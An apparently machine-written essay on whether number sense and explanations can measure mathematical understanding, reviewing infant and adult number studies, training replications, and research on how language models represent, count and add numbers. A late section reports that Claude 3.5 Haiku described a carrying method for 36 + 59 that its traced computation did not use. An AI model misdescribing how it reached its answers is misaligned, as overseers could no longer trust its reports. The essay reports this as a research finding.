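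A referee reads a finished text, but a reader who is stuck may learn more by asking questions. Collins and colleagues studied mathematicians working interactively with language models that are now out of date. According to Petrov and colleagues, the results showed that correctness and perceived helpfulness were correlated but could diverge substantially. That distinction still matters for anyone who wants to know what readers gain.

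But people can feel helped by a proof without understanding it, so a more direct test would give them a proof and then a new problem that needs the same idea. One group could read the Gaussian proof about sums of two squares and another the proof that expands brackets, and both could then try the version with x² + 2y². An AI prover would get credit if people who read its proof did better on the new problem than those who read a different one.

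### Can a prover understand what it can't explain?

Explaining is a separate skill from understanding. Tao describes how, as a frustrated young mathematician, he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with notes. By struggling through such papers, he came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking, and he later sought out Bourgain's papers. They were hard to read, but it would have been a mistake to infer that Bourgain didn't understand them.

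The same caution applies to AI. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), a prover's training does not favour legible proofs over illegible ones. Style also depends partly on instructions. When Petrov and colleagues strongly urged models to be brief, the models' conciseness ratings rose sharply, but their accuracy fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points, often because they left out necessary steps.

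Good style can mislead readers. Tao says that AI prose often dwells on trivial points and rushes through the new ones, but he also worries about very polished prose. Readers can tell where the difficulty is from a human author's apologetic remark or a lemma proved with unusual care. If a prover removes all such signs, the proof may be hard to learn from but easy to read, so it would still get a high readability score.

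In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests treating comprehensibility as a kind of compression. On this view, a proof is easier to understand if it is short relative to a shared library of known concepts, and software might search for shorter versions of a proof that a machine has already found. Length does matter, as the work on the Riemann proof shows, but it can't be the only criterion. The edition of the shortened Riemann proof meant for readers is roughly four times as long as the compact one. The one-word proof by `ring` explains nothing, though it is about as short as a proof can be. Letovsky allows that there may be other criteria.

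He also sees the complaint that AI proofs are incomprehensible as moving the goalposts. People name some achievement as a sign of intelligence, then say it doesn't show real intelligence when a machine manages it. This reply is fair to anyone who takes our confusion about a proof as evidence that the machine doesn't understand it either, but less fair to people who follow Thurston, because he set human understanding as the goal in 1994.

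A harder problem is that people have limited time and memory. Suppose the shortest proof of some theorem took a million pages. No prover could make it readable, however well it understood the theorem, so the prover would do badly on a test based on readers' understanding. Supporters of this view can answer that they want to know what a proof contributes to human mathematics, so human limits should count. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) predicts that human attention will become the scarce resource, and says it is unclear what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members had read.

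But on that answer, the score no longer measures the prover's own understanding. Nobody can read a million pages, but a mathematician who wanted to measure that understanding could pick one lemma and ask the prover why the proof needs it, what would go wrong without it, and where else the same idea would work.

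## How people acquire number, and how much mathematics rests on it

Explaining why a proof needs a particular lemma requires a good deal of mathematical knowledge, but some psychologists think mathematical ability starts with something more basic: number sense, a feeling for quantity that people share with other animals. If they are right, a test of number sense might show something about how well a person understands mathematics, and supporters of the second view would have a reason to adapt it for AI. So it matters whether number sense is a foundation of human mathematics or merely accompanies it.

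Psychologists use "number sense" to mean the capacity to perceive and compare quantities without counting. They attribute this capacity to an approximate number system, which represents quantities with an error that grows with their size. Teachers often use the term for flexible judgement with numbers, such as seeing that 99 + 57 must be one less than 157.

### Comparing without counting

*Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants* (Xu and Spelke, 2000) used boredom to test whether infants can tell 8 dots from 16. Sixteen infants saw a series of pictures, all with 8 dots for half the infants and all with 16 for the rest. Once an infant's looking time had fallen by half, the infant saw six new pictures that alternated between 8 dots and 16. Twelve of the sixteen infants looked longer at the number that was new to them. The average looking time was 6.2 seconds for the new number and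 4.7 seconds for the old one.

Sixteen dots usually cover more paper than eight, so the infants might have noticed the amount of black instead of the number. To prevent this, Xu and Spelke made the dots larger in the first series of 8-dot pictures, so that both groups saw the same total area and brightness on average. In the test pictures, all the dots were the same size and equally crowded. The 16-dot test pictures therefore had more total area than the 8-dot ones, but both groups were used to the same area, so the difference gave neither group a reason to prefer its new number.

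When Xu and Spelke repeated the experiment with 8 and 12 dots, another sixteen infants looked at both for about the same time. Hyde and Spelke (2010) report that to tell two numbers apart, newborns need a ratio of 1:3, six-month-olds 1:2 and nine-month-olds 2:3. The original experiments used small samples, and the result for 8 and 16 was only narrowly statistically significant, but researchers have since found similar limits with sequences of sounds and actions.

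Small numbers are an exception. Infants in several studies could tell 2 objects from 3 but not 4 from 6, although the ratio is the same. Xu and Spelke suggest that infants track up to three objects as separate individuals, and treat a larger collection as a single group with an approximate size. Psychologists call the tracking system parallel individuation. It may matter more than the approximate system when children learn their first number words.

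Educated adults seem to treat even written digits partly as quantities. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how adults decide which of two digits is larger. They might recall a memorised answer, count from one digit to the other, or compare the digits much as they would compare two lengths. According to the Psychonomic Society's *More than a line*, participants did worse when the digits were close together, such as 2 and 3, than when they were far apart, such as 2 and 8 (the distance effect). They also did worse with larger digits, so 7 and 9 were harder than 2 and 4 (the size effect). Both effects would be expected if people compare digits like lengths. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, are among those who have looked for these effects in language models.

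### The Weber model

The standard model of these comparisons assumes that the same set of dots gives a slightly different impression of quantity at each glance. For a set of a dots, the impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean a and standard deviation wa. For a set of b dots, the mean is b and the standard deviation is wb. The number w is the person's Weber fraction, which measures how imprecise their sense of quantity is.

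The person picks the set that gives the larger impression. If a is the larger number, the difference between the two impressions has mean a − b. Its standard deviation is w√(a² + b²), because the variances of independent errors add. The person is right whenever this difference comes out positive, so the chance of picking the larger set is

Φ(|a − b| / (w√(a² + b²))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean.

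Someone with w = 0.15 who compares 10 dots with 12 will be right about 80% of the time, because the fraction is 2 / (0.15 × √244), or about 0.85, and Φ(0.85) is about 0.80. For 10 dots and 20, the fraction is 10 / (0.15 × √500), or about 2.98, and they will be right over 99% of the time.

If both numbers double, to 20 and 24, the top and bottom of the fraction also double, so the chance of being right stays at 80%. The model makes this chance depend only on the ratio of the two numbers. It therefore predicts a distance effect, because moving the numbers apart raises their ratio, and a size effect, because making both larger while keeping the same gap lowers it. With 100 and 102 dots, the same person would be right only 54% of the time.

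Exact arithmetic needs more than the approximate system and the tracking of small sets. Someone looking at 100 dots and 101 dots could hardly do better than guess which set was larger, but the difference matters in arithmetic, where 101 is prime and 100 is not. Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke (2004) accept that neither system supports fractions, negative numbers "or even exact integers", but they still think those concepts are rooted in the two systems. Anyone who agrees needs to explain how a child gets from rough quantities and sets of three to exact numbers of any size.

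### How children learn exact number

Carey and colleagues (2017) trace the debate back to Jean Piaget, who thought children had no concept of the whole numbers until they were 5 or 6. His evidence was that younger children fail tests of conservation, in which they have to realise that spreading out a row of objects doesn't change how many there are. In 1978 Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel argued that even young two-year-olds follow the principles of counting, which are to say the number words in a fixed order, match one word to each object, and use the last word for the size of the set. Gelman and Gallistel concluded that an innate list of mental symbols for numbers helps children learn to count.

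The psychologist Karen Wynn used a task, now called Give-N, that shows how little some young children who can count understand about numbers. In the version described in *Language Access is a Catalyst for Early Numerical Abilities*, a child has ten rubber ducks and a plate that serves as a pond. The experimenter first asks the child to put one duck in the pond, and after each attempt asks the child to count the ducks to make sure. If the child gets the number right, the experimenter next asks for one more, and if not, for one fewer.

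*Early number word learning* classifies a child as a two-knower if they correctly give two objects at least two times out of three but can't do the same for three. Many two-knowers can recite the number words well past "three", but grab a few ducks when asked for three. Children become one-knowers, then two-knowers, then three-knowers, and some then become four-knowers. Usually between the ages of three and a half and four, they work out how to use counting to produce larger sets. Psychologists then call them cardinal-principle knowers, because they have grasped that the last word in a count gives the size of the set.

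In Susan Carey's influential account of this change, a child first learns "one", "two" and "three" as words for sets small enough to track as individuals, with help from the parts of language that mark quantity, such as plurals. The child then notices that moving to the next word in the counting list corresponds to adding one object, and infers that this holds for the rest of the list. *Beyond Fast Mapping* (Carey, 2011) argues that learning a word sometimes requires creating a new concept, rather than attaching the word to an existing one.

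On this account, the approximate number system contributes very little. Le Corre and Carey (2007) conclude that it plays "no role" in giving the words "one" to "four" their first meanings. Le Corre and Carey (2008), in *Why the verbal counting principles are constructed out of representations*, add that children can't estimate the size of sets larger than four until about six months after they become cardinal-principle knowers. If "seven" got its meaning from the approximate system, a child who had just learned to count out seven ducks should also be able to look at seven dots and guess a number close to seven.

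Other psychologists doubt that children make the inference Carey describes. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008), in *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, argue against it. One difficulty is that a child who has checked the pattern only up to three or four has no evidence about what happens after that, and the list might start again at some point, as the hours do on a clock. Barner (2017), in *Language, procedures, and the non-perceptual origin of number word meanings*, goes further, arguing that children don't learn the whole numbers from perceptual systems of either kind.

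The most direct evidence on Carey's inference comes from asking children about successors. Every whole number has a successor, the next number, which is exactly one greater. An experimenter can test whether a child understands this by putting four toys in a box, adding another, and asking whether there are now five or six. A child who had made the inference should find the question easy.

In *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?* (2012), Davidson, Eng and Barner tested 84 cardinal-principle knowers, children who can count sets correctly. Many did not know that successive numbers in their count list always differ by one, and they often couldn't say which of two numbers was greater. In *To infinity and beyond* (2017), Pierina Cheung, Miriam Rubenson and David Barner tested 100 children aged four to seven on whether they could give the successor of any number they could count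 to, and whether they knew that every number has one. Children managed both only at about five and a half or six, roughly two years after they had learned to count sets correctly.

This is a serious problem for Carey's account, because an insight that comes two years later can't turn a child into a cardinal-principle knower. The finding also recalls Benny, the boy who scored well on his mathematics tests while following rules that made no sense. A four-year-old who always gives the right number of ducks is following a correct procedure, but may not know the most basic fact about the numbers. Lean includes that fact in its definition of the natural numbers as zero and everything that can be reached from it by taking successors.

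Researchers also disagree about whether children learn number suddenly or gradually. Piantadosi and colleagues (2012) argue that children's performance on Give-N changes too abruptly for a learner who only builds up associations between words and sets. Geary (2026), in *The Evolved System for Conceptual Understanding*, thinks mathematical concepts form slowly, as a general system for learning concepts picks out what many varied experiences have in common. The successor findings suggest that both could be partly right, since children may learn the counting procedure quickly but take years to understand it. Geary also thinks the approximate number system may help children with the smallest numbers but can't by itself explain insights like the successor rule.

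### Number sense and success in mathematics

The approximate number system might still support mathematics in some other way. If it does, people with a sharper number sense should tend to be better at mathematics.

*Individual differences in non-verbal number acuity correlate with maths achievement* (Halberda, Mazzocco and Feigenson, 2008) tested this with 64 fourteen-year-olds from a school district near Baltimore. The students saw a mix of blue and yellow dots for a fifth of a second, too briefly to count, and said which colour had more. Their Weber fractions, estimated from 80 trials each, ranged from 0.119 to 0.567. Under the Weber model, the sharpest student would be right about 86% of the time when comparing 10 dots with 12, and the least sharp about 59%.

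Halberda and colleagues had the same students' scores on standard mathematics tests going back to kindergarten. Students with a sharper number sense at fourteen had scored higher in every year for which there were results. The Weber fraction accounted for between 12% and 33% of the variation in scores, depending on the year and the test. Its relationship with third-grade scores was weaker but still present after they controlled for 16 other measures, including intelligence, reading and visual working memory.

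This was an impressive result for a ten-minute test with no numerals. But the students took the dot test years after the mathematics tests, so their number sense may have improved because they had done more mathematics, or done it better. Halberda and colleagues recognised this possibility, pointing out that adults with a mathematical education have a sharper number sense than adults in indigenous cultures who lack that education.

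However, more education doesn't seem to keep sharpening the number sense. *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* reports a median Weber fraction of 0.140 for a group with advanced mathematical training and 0.139 for a control group. Across the two groups, mathematics achievement did not correlate significantly with the Weber fraction.

Larger bodies of evidence show a much weaker link than the Baltimore study. *Associations of non-symbolic and symbolic numerical magnitude processing with mathematical competence* (Schneider, Beeres and colleagues, 2016) combined 284 results from 45 articles, with 17,201 participants. The average correlation between skill at comparing dots and mathematical competence was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 6%. The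 correlation was slightly higher for comparing written digits, at 0.30.

The link also depended on the kind of mathematics. For dots and digits together, the correlation was 0.41 with tests of early number skills and 0.38 with mental arithmetic. It was only about 0.21 with tests based on the school curriculum, and about the same with a mixed group of tasks that included geometry and mathematical reasoning. So the correlation was weakest for some of the tasks that seem closest to understanding. The correlation barely changed with age. Supporters of the foundation view could cite this as support, but Schneider and colleagues point out that an early advantage could carry forward through later schooling even if number sense had stopped mattering.

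Part of the correlation may come from the ability to suppress a misleading response rather than from a sense of number. In some dot pictures, the set with fewer dots has larger ones, and a person has to ignore their size to answer correctly. *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control, Not Non-Verbal Number Acuity* (Gilmore, Attridge and colleagues, 2013) argues that this ability may explain the link with mathematics. It probably doesn't explain all of it. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the average correlation was still 0.16 in studies that controlled for general mental abilities, compared with 0.27 in studies that didn't.

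Tasks that use written numbers correlate more strongly with mathematical competence than dot comparison does. *Associations of Number Line Estimation With Mathematical Competence* (Schneider, Merz and colleagues, 2018) reports an average correlation of 0.44 for number line estimation, in which a child marks where a number belongs on a line. That makes sense, since a child has to know what ¾ means to place it correctly but can compare dots without knowing any written numbers.

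### Training number sense

If number sense supports mathematics, training it should improve mathematical performance. Joonkoo Park and Elizabeth Brannon tested this with adults in 2013 and 2014. In their training task, approximate arithmetic, participants watched two sets of dots move behind a screen one after the other, imagined the total, and compared it with a new set. Other trials involved subtraction. Before and after several 25-minute sessions, participants solved as many two- and three-digit additions and subtractions as they could in ten minutes. Those who had practised with dots improved far more than those who had done other tasks.

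Park, Brannon and Emily Szkudlarek later tried to repeat this in four new experiments with 318 people in total, described in *Failure to replicate the benefit of approximate arithmetic training* (Szkudlarek, Park and Brannon, 2021). The table gives the average number of extra problems each group solved after training.

| Experiment | Approximate arithmetic | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, first | 9.3 | No training 0.3 |
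| 2013, second | 15 | Ordering numerals 5.1, general knowledge 6.1 |
| 2014 | 14 | Ordering numerals 5, comparing dots −2.9, visual memory 4.4 |
| New, first (two sessions only) | 4.3 | Ordering numerals 10 |
| New, second | 5.2 | Ordering numerals 7.3, judging ranges of dots 5.5 |
| New, third | 8.0 | Ordering numerals 6.1 |
| New, fourth | 7.1 | Comparing dots 10 |

None of the differences in the new experiments was statistically significant. When Szkudlarek and colleagues pooled old and new data from 486 people, the group trained in approximate arithmetic clearly outperformed only the group with no training. They calculated that the pooled results were seven times more likely if the type of training made no difference than if it did. Every group in the new experiments improved, probably because people do better the second time they take a similar test. Szkudlarek and colleagues think the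 original experiments were too small and overestimated the effect by chance. I find this convincing, particularly because two of the three researchers were revising their own earlier conclusion.

Even the original result wouldn't have shown that a sharper number sense improves arithmetic. Approximate arithmetic also exercises visual memory, and Szkudlarek and colleagues say there is no evidence that it lowers anyone's Weber fraction. They cite another experiment in which people practised comparing numbers of dots for a long time and got no better at ordinary arithmetic.

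The results for children are mixed. *Approximate Arithmetic Training Improves Informal Math Performance in Low Achieving Preschoolers* describes an experiment in which first-graders did a sum test faster after one session with dots than after a session judging line lengths or brightness. A second experiment found the same. In a large study in India, children who played games with dots and shapes got better at such tasks and were still ahead a year later, but they did not improve at symbolic mathematics.

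*A multilevel meta-analysis on the causal effect of approximate number system training* (2021) combined 11 studies with 754 participants. The average benefit for symbolic mathematics was 0.11 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results changed the estimate to −0.04, with an uncertainty range of −0.58 to 0.50. The training may still help, but nobody has reliably shown that it does.

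### Mathematicians in a brain scanner

The best evidence that advanced mathematics is connected with basic number comes from brain imaging. For *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (2016), Amalric and Dehaene scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics of equal standing. The participants heard short statements, had four seconds to think about each, and judged whether it was true, false or meaningless. Some statements were mathematical, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant", and others were about nature and history.

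The mathematicians got 63% of the mathematical statements right and the other academics got 37%, where guessing would give 33%. While the mathematicians thought about algebra, analysis, geometry or topology, a network of areas towards the top, front and lower sides of the brain became active. The same areas responded in both groups when people did simple sums or looked at numerals. The network hardly overlapped with the areas that process language. The result held when Amalric and Dehaene left out every statement that referred even indirectly to numbers, and when they compared easy mathematical statements with hard ones about other subjects.

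This is evidence against the idea that mathematical thought is just a use of language, but weaker evidence that mathematical thought depends on the approximate number system. Amalric and Dehaene located the number areas using numerals and sums, which people learn at school, rather than dot comparisons. They rely on other studies to connect those areas with the number sense of infants and monkeys. A brain area can also take part in two activities without one being the foundation of the other.

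Brain scans of people who are already experts also cannot show what caused what. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari says it is unclear whether learning arithmetic provides a foundation for advanced mathematics or becoming an expert changes how a person does arithmetic. He suggests teaching advanced concepts to people who aren't mathematicians and studying how their brains change.

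### What could justify a number-sense test

A test might measure mathematical understanding by testing an ability that is part of it. Comparing dots is a poor candidate for such an ability. Six-month-old infants can do it, and Geary notes that many other species can judge which of two sets is larger without forming a general concept of exact number. People with advanced mathematical training also seem to do it no better than anyone else.

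A test can also be useful if it measures something that reliably goes with understanding. But a correlation of 0.24 is too weak for this. If both scores follow bell curves, a person who is above average at comparing dots has about a 58% chance of being above average at mathematics, compared with 50% by chance. The case would be stronger if training that sharpened people's number sense improved their understanding of mathematics more than the same amount of practice at something else.

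Number-sense tests may have a more modest use with young children. Schneider and colleagues suggest that comparing dots could help identify children at risk of difficulties before they know any numerals. Some children with dyscalculia, a specific difficulty in learning arithmetic, have a less precise number sense than others their age. But a screening test only has to predict which children will need help, and it can do that without measuring what they understand.

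To find out whether a child understands what arithmetic depends on, a teacher would do better to ask about successors, the numbers you get by adding one. A child might say that four toys and one more make five, that the same thing would happen with any number, and that there is no biggest number because you can always add one. That child has understood something that arithmetic depends on, even if they are bad at comparing dots.

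## Whether language models have a number sense, and what it would show

Language models learn about numbers mostly from text, without having to compare two piles of objects. Yet researchers have found human-like patterns in how these models represent numbers, including a scale on which small numbers are spaced further apart than large ones. If such patterns helped a model to do mathematics, a test for them might reveal something about an AI prover. But they might just be a by-product of learning from human text, with little bearing on mathematical ability.

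### Numbers inside the network

A language model processes tokens, each of which may be an entire number or part of one, in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of values called a hidden state. Researchers can measure the distance between two hidden states to test, for example, whether a model represents 2 as closer to 3 than to 9.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured these distances for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which are all small models by current standards. On a linear scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 110 and 120. On a logarithmic scale, distance depends on the ratio, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. The logarithmic scale fitted better in all the layers Cacioli focused on, which were the second half of each network. In Llama's best layers, the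 logarithmic scale's correlation with the measured distances was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear scale.

How well people compare two quantities also depends on the ratio between them, as the Weber model describes. Cacioli tested whether this was true of the models by asking them which of two expressions was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75.2% of the time when one quantity was 5% larger than the other, and 89.2% of the time when it was three times as large. Cacioli estimated Weber fractions of 0.20 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen, both within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, and 0.53 for Mistral. The estimates are very uncertain, and Qwen's could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.53.

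Llama's pattern of errors doesn't look human, either. Under the Weber model, a person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would be right about 57% of the time at the smallest difference and over 99% of the time at the largest. Llama did much better than that on close pairs and much worse on pairs that were far apart. Many of its errors may have come from interpreting the expressions rather than comparing them.

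When Cacioli wrote the numbers in ordinary digits, Llama and Qwen were right 99.9% of the time, so a compressed scale didn't stop them from comparing numbers exactly. Mistral had the same kind of scale but scored 50% because its answer depended on the order of the options. Having a compressed scale was evidently not enough for a model to compare numbers well.

Cacioli also changed the hidden states, pushing them in the direction that corresponded to larger numbers. In an early layer of Llama, this shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a push in a random direction. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the push had little more effect than a random one. The later layers may use size in some way that a simple push can't affect, but a clear pattern in the hidden states evidently doesn't prove that the model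 relies on it.

The way people write numbers also affects the hidden states. A second study by Cacioli, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), found that six models had extra distance between their hidden states for numbers with different digit counts, such as 9 and 10 or 99 and 100. It found no such gap at 15, or between hot and cold temperatures, although English has separate words for them. Only two of the models, Gemma and Qwen, could sort numbers by digit count. The gap had little effect on behaviour. Four models compared numbers almost perfectly, and were only slightly more confident when the two numbers differed in length.

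Similarly, people's reaction times jump at multiples of ten when they compare two-digit numbers. But we can't learn much about quantity itself from either effect. In binary, numbers get longer at 2, 4, 8 and 16, so a model that had learned only binary numerals would presumably have gaps there instead.

Hu and colleagues studied how four models represent the numbers 1 to 9. They used the similarity of two numbers' hidden states as a stand-in for how long a comparison would take, but didn't test whether the models could compare the numbers. The hidden states had nearly the same arrangement whether a sentence was about counting apples or adding, and this arrangement mostly matched the human distance effect, in which people find close numbers harder to compare.

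People find larger numbers harder to compare. This size effect was less regular in Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra mathematical training. It appeared in sentences about a greater number or the next number, but not in sentences about a smaller number or the previous one. The model also represented whether a number was odd or even in a direction almost at right angles to the direction for its size. This separation is useful in mathematics, where it can matter more that 9 is odd than that it is close to 8. One model can't establish a trend, but the extra training seems to have made this model's representation of number less like a person's in at least one way.

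### Errors on close numbers

Some models make more mistakes when numbers are close together. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports this for a model that had to learn from examples in its input which of two three-digit numerals was larger. With 8,192 examples, the model was 97% accurate when one number was half the other, but only 68% accurate when they differed by a fifteenth. It also made more mistakes on close cases when it judged whether the sum of two numbers was greater than a third number.

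Effects like this can depend on the test. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes two tests of models on ordered items. On one test, accuracy was higher for items six steps apart than for neighbours in 82 of 110 combinations of model and type of item. On the other, 15 of 22 models showed the reverse. A distance effect on a single test is therefore weak evidence that a model has a general sense of order, let alone of number.

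### Estimating and counting in images

Psychologists usually test number sense with dots, and many current models accept images, so researchers can give people and models much the same task. In *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people and five models pictures of 100 black squares and white circles. They asked for an estimate of the proportion of squares, and whether "a few", "some", "many" or "most" of the objects were squares.

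People were generally accurate. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, came fairly close to them, while GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 tended to underestimate when more than half the objects were squares. Montero and colleagues didn't estimate Weber fractions, so their results don't show whether the models' errors grew with quantity as people's do.

The results for words show that a model can use a word correctly without using it as people do. People most often chose "most" when they thought that 91% to 100% of the objects were squares, while the reasoning models most often used it for proportions between 51% and 70%. The models' usage was unlike people's but not wrong, since the dictionary meaning of "most" includes a proportion such as 55%. GPT-4o, however, often used "most" for proportions below half, which is a mistake.

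Counting has a clearer standard of success. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with public weights on 10,800 artificial images that varied the size, spacing and appearance of the objects. The four stronger models were right 95% of the time for 1 to 4 objects, 86% for 5 to 20, and 52% for 20 to 100, although they only had to pick the right answer from a list. All seven models underestimated the number of objects when there were more than 50.

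This looks like the human pattern of exact judgement for small sets and rough estimates for large ones. But Fu and colleagues found that the models' mistakes probably had little to do with seeing. Even in the weaker models, a simple classifier could read the number of objects from the early image-processing layers. The stronger and weaker models differed mainly in the later layers, where the language part turned that information into an answer. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly divides counting into recognising objects, representing how many there are, and putting the number into words. A wrong count could come from a failure at any of these stages.

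Newer models can be far more exact. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, gave nine models pictures of dots and found the largest number that each could count correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Largest number of dots |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Grok 4.5 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 mini | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 |

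Some of these figures are rough, and Claude Sonnet 5's could be anywhere from 6 to 50. The models also didn't have to answer at a glance. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically wrote over 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning for a picture with 150 dots, so it may have been counting in some way. Success with dots didn't carry over to photographs of everyday scenes with 8 to 80 objects, where the best model was exactly right only 52% of the time.

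### Choosing and inventing shortcuts

*SenseMath* tests number sense as teachers use the term, to mean flexible judgement. It uses problems such as 98 × 14, which is easier if you notice that 98 is 100 − 2 and work out 1,400 − 28. Each problem comes with a similar one that is supposed to have no useful shortcut.

When prompted for step-by-step reasoning, the five models used a shortcut on 20% to 39% of the four-digit problems that had one. When prompted to rely on number sense, they used one on 68% to 86%. The number-sense prompt improved GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points but didn't help the two smallest models. So the models could use shortcuts more often than they did by default. Using fewer isn't necessarily a weakness, because a system that can multiply reliably needs shortcuts less than a person does.

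The models did much worse when they had to judge whether a problem had a shortcut. They correctly rejected only 0% to 21% of the problems without one, and GPT-4o-mini answered yes every time. They also had trouble writing pairs of problems in which one had a shortcut and the other did not. Only 2% to 24% of the pairs passed all six automatic checks.

Some of the test's examples are doubtful, however. Supposedly 47 × 40 has no shortcut, but many people would work out 47 × 4 and add a zero. For 33 × 87, supposedly nobody could rule out any of the four possible answers without doing the multiplication. But 3 × 7 = 21, so the answer has to end in 1, which rules out two of the four. The judging test used a filtered set of problems that may have left these out. Even so, a model could sometimes have been right to see a shortcut where the answer key had none. This doesn't excuse GPT-4o-mini, which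 always answered yes and so didn't distinguish between problems.

The models did badly at these tasks, which suggests that they had procedural knowledge of shortcuts without the matching conceptual knowledge. But all five models were small or mid-sized, so we can't infer from these results how the systems behind the proofs of autumn 2026 would do.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

To find out what a model does when it calculates, researchers have to look inside it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of a language model with a component that imitates them but is easier to interpret, which let them graph the steps from a question to an answer. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 with a second paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku (Willison, 2025, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*).

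One of the questions was 36 + 59. Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't add the ones, carry, and then add the tens. It used two paths at the same time:

- **Size.** One path combined rough values of the two numbers to estimate the sum.
- **Last digit.** The other combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5.

Together, these determine the sum. If the first path puts it between 88 and 97, it must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

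The first path is something like an approximate number sense, but the second is exact and depends on writing numbers in base ten. The part that handled 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. For example, it helped to predict the year of a journal issue from its volume number, which requires adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. So the model could use what it had learned in more than one setting, which is some evidence that it hadn't just memorised sums.

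In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a related method in three other models. They describe the hidden states for numbers as lying on a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. Height on the staircase corresponds to the size of the number. The position around it repeats, so with a period of 10, numbers that end in the same digit are directly above one another. Their full description combines periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

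Adding then becomes rotation. With a period of 10, each unit is a turn of 36°. The 6 in 36 is at 216° and the 9 in 59 is at 324°. Their sum is 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. With a period of 100, each unit is 3.6°, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. Those angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. In theory, the period-100 circle would be enough for this sum, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would give the wrong answer. The period-10 circle tolerates much larger errors because it keeps last digits 36° apart.

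A network can't simply add the angles, because what it stores is closer to their sines and cosines. It has to calculate something equivalent to

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The right-hand side has the same form as ac − bd, the real part of the product of two complex numbers in the Gaussian proof about sums of two squares. To support their account, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced some of the networks' internal values with values calculated from a helix, and the networks kept much of their ability to add.

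Cacioli's logarithmic scale doesn't rule out the helix. Cacioli planned to look for repeating patterns only if the logarithmic scale fitted badly, which it didn't. The same hidden state can contain a rough measure of size and a precise record of the last digit, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths show how a model could use both.

### A false account of a correct method

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The trace of its computation shows that it used a different method.

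The mismatch between the model's method and its explanation makes sense given how the model learned. Its training text contains many explanations people have written of how to add, so it can produce a good one. But training rewarded it for predicting the right number, so it could develop any method that worked, whether or not the method matched the explanation.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to question an AI prover as Erlwanger questioned Benny. Benny's rule was wrong, so Erlwanger could look for the particular wrong answers it predicted. All correct methods of addition give the same answers, so more sums would not reveal that Claude 3.5 Haiku had used a method other than the one taught in school.

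A model's mistakes might show whether it adds the way it says it does. Forgetting to carry in 36 + 59 gives 85 and can't give 105, but a model that combined the correct last digit with an estimate that was too high could easily answer 105. An examiner who saw many such mistakes would have reason to doubt the model's account of its method, even without looking inside it.

The finding concerns a model that answered without first writing out its working. A model that writes out each column of a sum may use what it has written, since every later token can depend on it. The trace is also an approximation, because it comes from a replacement for parts of the model. Still, the example shows that a fluent and mathematically correct explanation can misdescribe how a model got its answer, which matters for tests that use explanations as evidence of proof comprehension.

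### What human-like effects would show

Human-like number effects in a model may just reflect how often people write different numbers. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in 500,000 web documents and found that small ones were much more common. On the curve that best fitted the counts, a number ten times as large appeared about a sixth as often. A system with limited capacity does best if it represents common values most precisely, and with frequencies like these, that produces a roughly logarithmic scale.

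The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because Cacioli didn't train models on text with different number frequencies. Frequency alone also can't explain the scale, because nouns about as common as the numbers didn't form a similar one. The models must also have learned something about the order of numbers, but they could have learned that from text as well. Six-month-old infants can't read, so their ability to tell 8 dots from 16 must have another source. A similar pattern in a person and a model therefore doesn't show that both have the same underlying ability.

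A very good system might not show the pattern at all. For a simple program that compares numbers exactly, 501 and 500 are no harder to compare than 501 and 5. Llama and Qwen were already almost perfect at comparing digits, and an AI prover can use other software for arithmetic. If a test gave credit for human-like errors, a prover could score lower as it became more accurate.

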